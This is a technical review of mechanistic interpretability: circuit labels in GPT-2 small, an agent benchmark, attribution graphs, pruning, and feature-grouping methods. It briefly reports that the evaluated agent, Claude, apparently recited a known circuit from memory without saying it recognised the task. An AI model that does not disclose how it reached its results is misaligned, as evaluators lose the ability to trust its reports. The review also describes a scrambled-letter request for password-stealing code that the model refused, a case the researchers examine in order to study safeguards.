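The name "Negative Name Mover" describes what heads 10.7 and 11.10 do on one task. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge against confident mistakes, but didn't test this.

Two results in the paper's appendices fit the name "Negative Name Mover" poorly. On repeated sequences of random tokens, these heads lowered the logit of the token that should come next, so their role isn't limited to names. Their effect also depended on other heads. When the researchers knocked out the Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 raised it.

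Copy suppression, a mechanism described in later work, could explain much of this. A head attends to an earlier token that the residual stream already represents strongly and reduces the model's confidence in that token. If the Name Movers haven't copied "Mary", such a head has less to suppress. This would also explain why the heads act on random tokens.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* summarises a 2024 analysis by Tigges and colleagues of the two-name task in another small model, Pythia-160M. Two of its heads suppress copies, but head 9.5 makes the model worse at the task by lowering the right name's score, while head 8.9 makes it better by lowering the wrong name's score. The published grouping separates them into negative and positive copy suppression heads because of these opposite effects, although they share a mechanism. It puts head 9.1, a Negative Name Mover, in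 a separate class.

For GPT-2 small, the 2026 paper still uses the 2022 label and hedging hypothesis because its purpose is to reproduce what the original researchers reported. That is reasonable for a replication test, but an agent with a better explanation of head 10.7 could lose marks for it.

### Published circuits as answer keys

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tests whether a language model can explain the parts of a circuit the way human researchers have. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives a list of components and 20 example prompts. It forms hypotheses about each component, runs experiments such as activation patching, and writes a short description. It then groups the components by function. OpenAI's GPT-5, the judge, matches each description to one in the original circuit paper.

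The researchers used six published circuits. Their answer key for the two-name task omits all eight Backup Name Movers, which leaves 18 heads in six classes. The Backup Name Movers were the most varied class in the 2022 diagram, so omitting them presumably makes the published grouping look tidier than it is.

The agent's results seemed competitive with the human explanations, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, but these calls brought no consistent improvement.

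#### Reciting the circuit from memory

One reason may be that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the two-name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed every head in five of the classes. It also added two wrong heads, 1.4 and 2.2, to the Duplicate Token class. During the test, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original terminology, so the researchers could easily have missed its prior knowledge if they hadn't asked directly.

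GPT-5, the judge, made more mistakes when it recited the circuit itself. It listed only two of the three Name Movers. It gave the S-Inhibition Heads as 7.6 and 7.9, but 7.6 isn't in the circuit, and it left out three of the real ones. These errors suggest that GPT-5 has read many summaries of the diagram and retained its general shape.

To test whether Claude used the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Below that level, Claude may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern through the noise, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

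Matching descriptions is also a lenient test. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies human recipients in social situations by attending to the person who isn't acting. According to the 2022 account, the head copies whatever name it attends to, and the S-Inhibition Heads steer it towards the right one. The agent examined each head separately, so it attributed to one head a function that several perform together. A judge that only has to choose the closest of six descriptions could still match the agent's conclusion to the Name Movers.

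#### When the answer key is wrong

Published labels can also be inaccurate. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be correct for the two-name task, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a general description of the head.

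A circuit can be a misleading answer key for search methods even when its algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from code, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, but resample ablation leaves it intact and so makes the connection seem unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had included the connection in their answer key but tested search methods based on resample ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues removed such connections from the key and made all three methods search for connections rather than heads, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

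A published circuit can be a useful starting point even if it is incomplete. Mueller and colleagues looked for the two signals sent by the four S-Inhibition Heads in the 2022 paper. When they assigned the signals to whole heads, the best match put the position signal in 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the token signal in 8.10. Splitting up the activity within heads gave an even better match. The 2022 diagram shows neither division.

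#### Checking the boxes without an answer key

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* also proposes a way to test how heads are grouped without relying on published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The test swaps the weights that determine where the two heads attend, then separately those that determine what they write. The average change in next-token probabilities across these swaps is treated as the distance between the heads.

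A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean tighter groups. For the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small, the human-made classes from 2022 scored 0.21. Random groups averaged −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03. The human classes therefore reflect some structure in the model, but 0.21 is far from a clean separation. For a larger GPT-2 model's circuit for naming the colours of objects, the published groups scored only 0.02.

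Another solution is to use models whose circuits researchers built in. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that explain circuits, based on InterpBench, an existing collection of such models. An agent can't recite these explanations from a famous paper, as Claude did with the two-name circuit. But Mueller and colleagues note that the circuits in InterpBench perform relatively simple tasks, so an agent that explains them well may still struggle with a model whose circuits nobody designed.

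## Attribution graphs and how they are pruned

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one output from one prompt, whereas the 2022 schematic describes how GPT-2 small handles a whole family of sentences. Most of the graph's nodes are features, and software computes the nodes and their connections before a researcher looks at them. The software then prunes most of the nodes and almost all of the edges. But compression starts earlier, when researchers replace parts of the model with something easier to read.

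### Replacing the MLP neurons

Ameisen and colleagues begin with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), an auxiliary network that they train to imitate a language model's MLP layers. Each feature in a CLT belongs to one layer. It reads the residual stream at that layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

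Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activity of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of the MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output. It also reduces the amount of feature activity, so only a few features are active on any token.

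The largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because it only included tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors in early layers feed into later ones, and a replacement model that disagrees with the original this often can't be used to explain a particular output without further correction.

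Researchers disagree about whether neurons need to be replaced. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, CLT features did better than per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to its own layer. Both did much better than the model's own neurons with small activations set to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, an older kind of auxiliary network, and traces circuits through the neurons directly. Using neurons would also avoid the errors that a trained replacement adds. The question remains open because sparse autoencoders aren't CLTs, and a sparse set of neurons may still be hard to label.

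### Correcting the replacement model for one prompt

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between the real MLP output and its imitation at every layer and token position, and add these differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, the numbers that rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer, at their values from that run.

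The local replacement model then matches the original's activity and output exactly on that prompt. It is built to match, so this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. For example, suppose the real MLP output in some direction is 10, of which the features supply 8 and the constant supplies 2. If an experimenter then weakens an earlier feature, the real output might fall to 5 and the features' share to 4. The constant still adds 2, so the local replacement model gives 6 instead of 5. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

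Freezing the attention patterns and denominators makes the effects between features linear. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the software can split a feature's input exactly into contributions from earlier nodes. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention moved between tokens but not why.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

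- the tokens of the prompt
- the features that are active on it, with a separate node for each token position
- error nodes, which carry the constant corrections
- the most likely next tokens

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. The weight adds up every linear route from what the source writes to what the target reads, whether through the residual stream alone or through attention heads. The part that goes through the residual stream alone is the virtual weight, which doesn't depend on the prompt. If a feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.75, it contributes 3 to the target. The contributions add up to the target's total input before its threshold.

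Token nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges. Tokens have none because the computation starts with them. An error node has causes inside the model, but the graph doesn't contain them, and Ameisen and colleagues say these nodes "pop out of nowhere".

Inactive features don't appear either, even though their inactivity may matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. This suppression may be why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but a default graph leaves out the suppressed features. The researchers found them by pairing prompts about a known and an unknown name, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt of each pair.

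Computing the edges takes one backward pass through the model for each target node, so the work grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, the software can start from the output and expand only the most influential nodes, leaving the rest out of the graph.

### A chain that cross-layer features hide

In many language models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers keep amplifying it. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature at every layer to keep amplifying the information. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to all later layers, so the CLT graph reduces this path to features in layer 1.

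This shortens the explanation considerably. For the same kind of prompt, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to have a missing step. If the dictionary of features lacks one step in a seven-step path, a researcher tracing backwards from the output cannot get past the gap.

But in the per-layer graph, some of the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, starting a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph leaves this chain out. If the original model does the same as the per-layer graph, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. A reader of the CLT graph would think that the model looks up the country once, and might wrongly expect that interrupting the process halfway would have little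 effect.

No later step can restore this chain, because it was never in the CLT graph. The completeness score doesn't reflect its absence, since the cross-layer features account for the activity well.

### Pruning by influence

The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with $A_{t,s}$ the share of target $t$'s input that comes from source $s$.
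2. Add up the influence along paths of every length. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so the total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

3. Score each node by its influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Rank the nodes by score and keep them from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total, by default 80%.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the edges that make up 98% of this total.

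With these settings, pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to read.

#### A four-node example

A made-up graph with a token T, a feature F, an error node E and one output O shows how the calculation works. The edges are:

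| Target | From T | From E | From F | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |
| O | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

After step 1, F gets 0.75 of its input from T and 0.25 from E, while O gets 0.2 from T, 0.2 from E and 0.6 from F. The minus sign has disappeared. The longest path has two steps, so $A^3$ and all higher powers are zero. The influence of T on O is therefore its direct share plus its share through F:

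$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.65$$

| Node | Direct influence on O | Influence through F | Total | Share of all influence | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| F | 0.60 | – | 0.60 | 37.5% | 78.1% |
| E | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 21.9% | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps nodes while their cumulative share doesn't exceed the threshold. With an 80% threshold, it keeps T and F and removes E. The edge cut-off removes none of the three remaining edges, since each accounts for far more than 2% of the total. The drawing shows T as F's only input, although a quarter of F's input came from E.

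At 70%, only T and O would remain, connected by the edge of −1, and a reader would conclude that the token makes the output less likely. In the full graph, T also contributes 3 of the 4 units that activate F, and so 2.25 of the 3 units that F adds to O. Its total effect is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, which is positive. Real graphs have far more nodes, so one cut rarely distorts a graph this much, but a correctly calculated edge can still mislead once the nodes and edges around it are removed.

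Taking absolute values also keeps two strong paths with opposite signs from cancelling, so both are likely to survive pruning. In the expanded weights of the Distill articles, opposite effects cancelled and a real connection vanished from the diagram. Effects can still cancel within a single edge, because an edge already sums many routes through attention heads and, for a cross-layer feature, many layers.

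### Two scores for what is missing

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from features and tokens and how much from error nodes.

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the tokens of the prompt without ending at an error node.
- The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It averages the error-free share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

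In the four-node example, the influence of T is 0.65 and that of E is 0.35, so the replacement score is 0.65. The completeness score averages over F, which gets 0.75 of its input from T and has an influence of 0.6, and O, which gets 0.8 from non-error nodes and has a weight of 1:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 1} \approx 0.78$$

In a pruned graph, nodes the software removed also count as errors. Removing E changes neither score, because E was already an error node. Removing F as well leaves only 0.2 of O's input explained, so both scores drop to 0.2.

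The replacement score is stricter because a path fails if an error enters anywhere along it. If 80% of the input is legible at every step, about 64% of a two-step path is legible but only 41% of a four-step path. This is probably why the longer paths of per-layer transcoders hurt them so much on this score. On a prompt in the style of a patent document, which ends "Examiner interviews are available via" and continues with "telephone", the two kinds of graph scored as follows:

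| Graph | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The researchers also tried four pruning thresholds on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
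| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04. Pruning from 55 to 27 removes fewer than a third as many nodes but lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The first nodes removed matter little, and the default threshold stops pruning at about the point where further cuts would lower the score much faster. The resulting graph still scores 0.17 lower than the largest graph in the table, which itself scores below 1.

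A graph can score highly without explaining the output. Information that frozen attention carries from one token to another counts as fully explained, even when the main question is why the model attended there. The scores are also calculated from the replacement model, so they can't show whether the original model computes the output in the same way.

#### A refusal that error nodes hide

The scores are most useful as a warning that a graph is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for an office macro that would steal passwords, written with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. The model refused. In the graph, features related to refusal are active just before the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. A reader can see that something in the request led to the refusal but can't trace what it was.

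The researchers think this is because scrambled text is unlike the text the CLT was trained on. That would be a serious limitation for safety work, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts on purpose.

### Checking graphs against the original model

Interventions on single case studies can confirm one mechanism at a time. Ameisen and colleagues also compared attribution graphs systematically with the original 18-layer model to find out how far to trust the graphs in general.

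In a test on 20 prompts, each feature was ablated in turn to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the change better than the strength of its direct edge to the output, which did better than the feature's activity. So it is reasonable to prune by influence rather than keep the most active features.

They then checked the predicted influence between pairs of features by ablating the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one, relative to its original activity. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranks the effects in exactly the right order. Few pairs had a high predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse.

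This is good evidence, but part of the agreement is almost guaranteed. If one feature directly excites another in the graph, turning off the first has to lower the second as long as the attention patterns stay fixed, because the edge is a linear calculation on the model's own weights. The researchers acknowledge this and regard knock-on effects, in which A changes B and B then changes C, as the real test. Influence has no sign, so the correlation also doesn't show whether the graph correctly predicts which features excite and which inhibit. The experiments held the attention patterns fixed, so they don't include any effect that a feature has by redirecting attention.

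The hardest test was for mechanistic faithfulness. The researchers perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way at one token position, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences compounded over further layers, as the direction of the change became gradually less accurate and its size could become very inaccurate.

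Larger CLTs, which reconstruct the original model's activity better, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause much of the error in size, because the original model would rescale a growing disturbance. Per-layer transcoders had similar problems, and their errors built up slightly faster over several layers.

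Each arrow in a graph is therefore a more reliable guide to the next step than a long chain of arrows is to the end result. Goodfire concluded from its replication that CLTs can find interesting structure, but it saw hints that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism down differently from the original model.

### The interactive graph

Even a pruned graph is too dense to print legibly, so Ameisen and colleagues publish it in an interactive interface. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, divide its screen into four panes:

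1. The whole graph, in which readers can click on any node and adjust how much the software filters out.
2. A list of the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects.
3. Details of the selected feature, including passages of text that activate it strongly and the next tokens it promotes or suppresses.
4. A smaller graph of the nodes that the reader has pinned, with room for labels and for merging similar nodes into one box.

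A researcher typically starts at the predicted token, looks at its strongest inputs, reads the example texts for one of them, labels and pins it, and then does the same for that input's own inputs. Repeating this many times produces the diagram in a paper. Anthropic's researchers use a larger version of the interface, with extra analysis tools that they removed from the public one.

Ameisen and colleagues list graph complexity among their method's main limitations and say that reading a graph still takes considerable time and effort. At two minutes per node, even the 55-node acronym graph would take almost two hours. Many features in a graph also play nearly the same role, so a reader may have to study several of them to understand one step. The researchers call their published accounts "simplified stories of even the limited understanding" that the graphs capture.

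Sceptical readers can use the interface to find nodes omitted from the hand-drawn schematic. But they can't recover anything that pruning removed before publication, and they have to interpret what they find themselves.

### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

Anyone can now make attribution graphs for some open models with tools that Anthropic released in May 2025. The main one is circuit-tracer, a software library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote during a fellowship programme at the company. It needs only a prompt, whereas earlier software needed a set of examples and a measure of success for each task. Hanna and colleagues used it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found the intermediate "Texas" step that Lindsey and colleagues had reported for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

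The *circuit-tracer* package (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the graph before pruning starts. It traces back only from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already account for 95% of the probability. Its documentation also gives a default limit of 7,500 features, which a prompt with a hundred active features per token would reach at 75 tokens.

Users need transcoders for every MLP layer, and training them takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,844 hours. Most users therefore rely on published transcoders. The documentation lists some for models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI with up to 27 billion parameters. Many are per-layer transcoders,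 so their graphs have the longer paths described above. Google DeepMind has published transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that circuit analysis can require a great deal of compute and suggests using sets with 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000. Nobody outside Anthropic can make new graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights aren't public.

The website Neuronpedia runs circuit-tracer for people who don't want to write code. It also adds labels generated by a language model, which save time but are another interpretation for readers to check. Neuronpedia accepts graphs made with other software if the files follow its format. Johnny Lin, who founded the site, reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) that users could now alter features from within a graph and scroll through graphs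 of longer prompts.

According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), circuit-tracer can now work with any model in the widely used Transformers library if the user supplies a simple mapping of the model's parts. The documentation still describes the component that makes this possible as experimental and slower than the default.

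In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a new kind of graph on Neuronpedia, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers with sparse features and draws the attention features as triangles. Clicking a triangle shows which earlier features led that attention feature to attend from one position to another. So far, users can make these graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

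In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (August 2026) released the software that now runs Neuronpedia's tools, including circuit tracing. Neuronpedia still featured its Circuit Tracer in late 2026. A link to a Neuronpedia graph can store which nodes a user pinned and how the user grouped them, so a reader can open an author's simplified diagram next to the graph it came from.

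## Grouping features into supernodes

Even after pruning, an attribution graph has dozens or hundreds of nodes, while the diagrams in published papers have only a few labelled boxes. To make such a diagram, a researcher keeps only the nodes that matter and merges those with similar roles into supernodes. This takes one to two researcher-hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). The paper reports an average of 6.6 groups and 34 grouped features in the 15 graphs that people annotated for the circuit-tracer library.

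### The "DAG" diagram

Ameisen and colleagues introduce supernodes with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The supernode for "Digital" combines three features for different uses of the word, because only its first letter matters here. All three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes.

The rest of the diagram is grouped in the same way. Three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The box for each word feeds features that promote its initial in the right position, such as "say D_" or "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of the answer. Other boxes represent that the model is writing an acronym and that the prompt already contains its N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect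 that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

The boxes look alike, so a reader can't tell from the drawing how many features each contains or how strongly it affects the output. "Say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one. The researchers tested each box by flipping the sign of all its features' activity, which barely changed the output for "say _A" and "say DA_". "Say _A" had a visible effect only when they set its activity to minus five times its original value. They attributed its weak effect partly to its having only one feature and partly to its acting indirectly, through "say DA_".

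### Why one idea has many features

The three "Digital" features are an example of feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary of features, a general feature tends to split into several specific ones. This is useful if the distinctions matter, but readers of the graph often want the general concept.

Feature splitting would explain why Ameisen and colleagues found no feature common to their twelve "during" prompts. They also found that features became less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder would therefore reduce the need for grouping but would capture less of the model's computation.

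A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one would otherwise cover. This can produce something like a "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles" feature, and a researcher who looks only for the general feature would then miss New York. Grouping the general and specific features into one supernode fills this gap in the diagram.

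Splitting also makes diagrams hard to compare. If features $a$ and $b$ promote "during" on one prompt and features $c$ and $d$ promote it on another, the diagrams for the two prompts could both correctly include a box labelled "say 'during'", even though the boxes share no features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that manual grouping makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises, since different members of a category may be active each time. They expect the solution to be a dictionary with several levels of abstraction, and other researchers have proposed nested versions of sparse autoencoders for this purpose.

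### Choosing and connecting the groups

No fixed rule determines which features belong in a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features that activate in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features by the directions they write in and by their connections in the graph, but "no automated method was sufficient" for all the groupings they needed. They describe the process as inherently somewhat subjective.

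A box can contain features that its label doesn't describe well. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box combines features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and some that respond to several unrelated things. One of these responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including it is defensible because it carries information about Jordan on this prompt, but its activity on another prompt wouldn't imply that the text is about basketball.

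The arrows between boxes also involve a choice. If $S$ is the source box and $T$ the target box, the strength of the arrow is

$$\frac{\sum_{n \in T} x_n \sum_{m \in S} A'_{n,m}}{\sum_{n \in T} x_n}$$

where $A'_{n,m}$ is the share of node $n$'s input that comes from node $m$, and $x_n$ is the fraction of $n$'s input that comes from outside its own box. Take a made-up box with two features. One gets all its input from outside, half of it from $S$. The other gets 80% of its input from its neighbour in the box and 10% from $S$, so its $x_n$ is 0.2. The arrow has the strength

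$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.43$$

whereas a simple average of 0.5 and 0.1 would give 0.3. The weighting makes sense, because a feature that mostly repeats its neighbour reveals little about what drives the box. It also means that moving one feature into or out of a box can change the arrows around it, even though nothing in the model has changed.

Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much information grouping loses or score the drawn diagrams, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups are coherent. In addition prompts, they could see exactly which number pairs activate each feature, and features that looked alike had distinct roles. This made them suspect that the diagrams leave out more than they appear to. They think it likely that boxes for ordinary-language prompts, such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request", also merge features that have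 specialised roles at different depths of the model.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few extra sentences. They work with Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt.
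2. It writes four or five probe prompts with a similar structure but different content, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
3. Software records where in each probe every feature is most active.
4. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name, and features that share both go into one supernode.

A single prompt is not enough to identify what a feature does. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature is most active on "is", so it could be detecting that word. On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)".

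The rules define four roles. A *dictionary* feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes. A *say-X* feature peaks on function words and is in layer 7 or later. A *relationship* feature is active across the whole sentence, and a *concept* feature peaks on a family of related content words. The method leaves out features that fit none of these roles or respond inconsistently.

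Researchers can trace each grouping decision to a threshold and change that threshold, which they can't do when someone groups features by intuition. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on pilot circuits and didn't test how much changing them would alter the groups. The rules also depend on a list of 87 English function words and didn't transfer cleanly to French.

#### Swapping one answer for another

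To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer a different question. On a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, they suppressed the features in the Indiana groups and amplified those in the Minnesota groups. The model's next token changed from "Indianapolis" to "St", the beginning of "St Paul". They ran 44,596 interventions across four kinds of question and compared the labelled groups with two controls. One control used the same number of random features from the same layers. The other used the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels.

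| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages measure how often the model's continuation contained the start of the intended new answer. For each pair, the researchers tried several combinations of groups and strengths and counted the best. They also searched over strengths for the controls. The controls matter because almost any large disturbance can stop a model from giving its original answer. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't lead the model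 to the intended new answer.

The groups weren't equally useful, though. Amplifying and suppressing all three kinds of group (city, state and capital) was the best choice for only 15% of the state pairs. Across the domains, leaving out the input group (here, the city) raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. So including a group can make it harder to redirect the model, even if the group's name is accurate.

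#### Automatic and human groups on the Dallas prompt

The Dallas prompt was the only state-capital prompt with a human-made grouping, so the comparison with people is small. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answers for 49 other states to "Austin", using either their automatic groups or the human ones to represent Texas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. Random features never succeeded, and the most influential features succeeded for at most six. The two-state difference is too small to favour either grouping, particularly since the groups they suppressed came from the automatic method in both cases.

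They also scored the two diagrams with the completeness and replacement scores used for whole graphs, counting every feature outside a box as unexplained:

| Diagram of the Dallas prompt | Features in boxes | Boxes | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of measurement, though this one comes from a different model. In the human diagram, a reader can trace only 30% of the influence on the answer all the way from the prompt through the boxes. The automatic diagram scores higher, but it has 22 times as many features, which makes the boxes harder to check by hand. Neither score tests the grouping itself. Both depend only on which features are in the boxes, so moving a feature from one box to another would not change them.

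The swaps move all the features for a city, a state or a capital together, so they are good evidence that the method assigns features to the right concept, but much weaker evidence about the boundaries between boxes, such as whether "Texas" and "Say (Texas)" should be separate. All four kinds of question have the same two-step form, and the paper doesn't compare its groups with those of another automatic method.

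### Clustering by inputs and outputs

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by what each one responds to in the prompt and how it affects the answer, rather than by labels. The units are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, so the method doesn't need a transcoder.

People usually label a feature by looking at the token on which it activates and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses influences from further away. They sampled 128 neurons from every layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. They therefore calculate an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each neuron and prompt:

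$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activity, $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ of the prompt, and $z_j$ is the logit of a likely next token. The input list shows which words the neuron's activity depends on, and the output list shows which answers' logits it raises or lowers.

To decide whether two neurons belong together, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, $a$, and of their output lists, $c$. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

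$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Suppose two neurons depend on the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have quite different effects ($c = 0.1$). An ordinary average would score the pair at 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. If one neuron raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, $c$ is negative and the score is 0. The method averages these scores over all prompts in which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing a network of similarities into groups. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

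They compared several versions on a set of questions about state capitals. With 64 clusters, the results included:

| Method | Unevenness of cluster sizes (lower is better) | Silhouette score (higher is better) | Pairs with wholly opposite effects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised clustering | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
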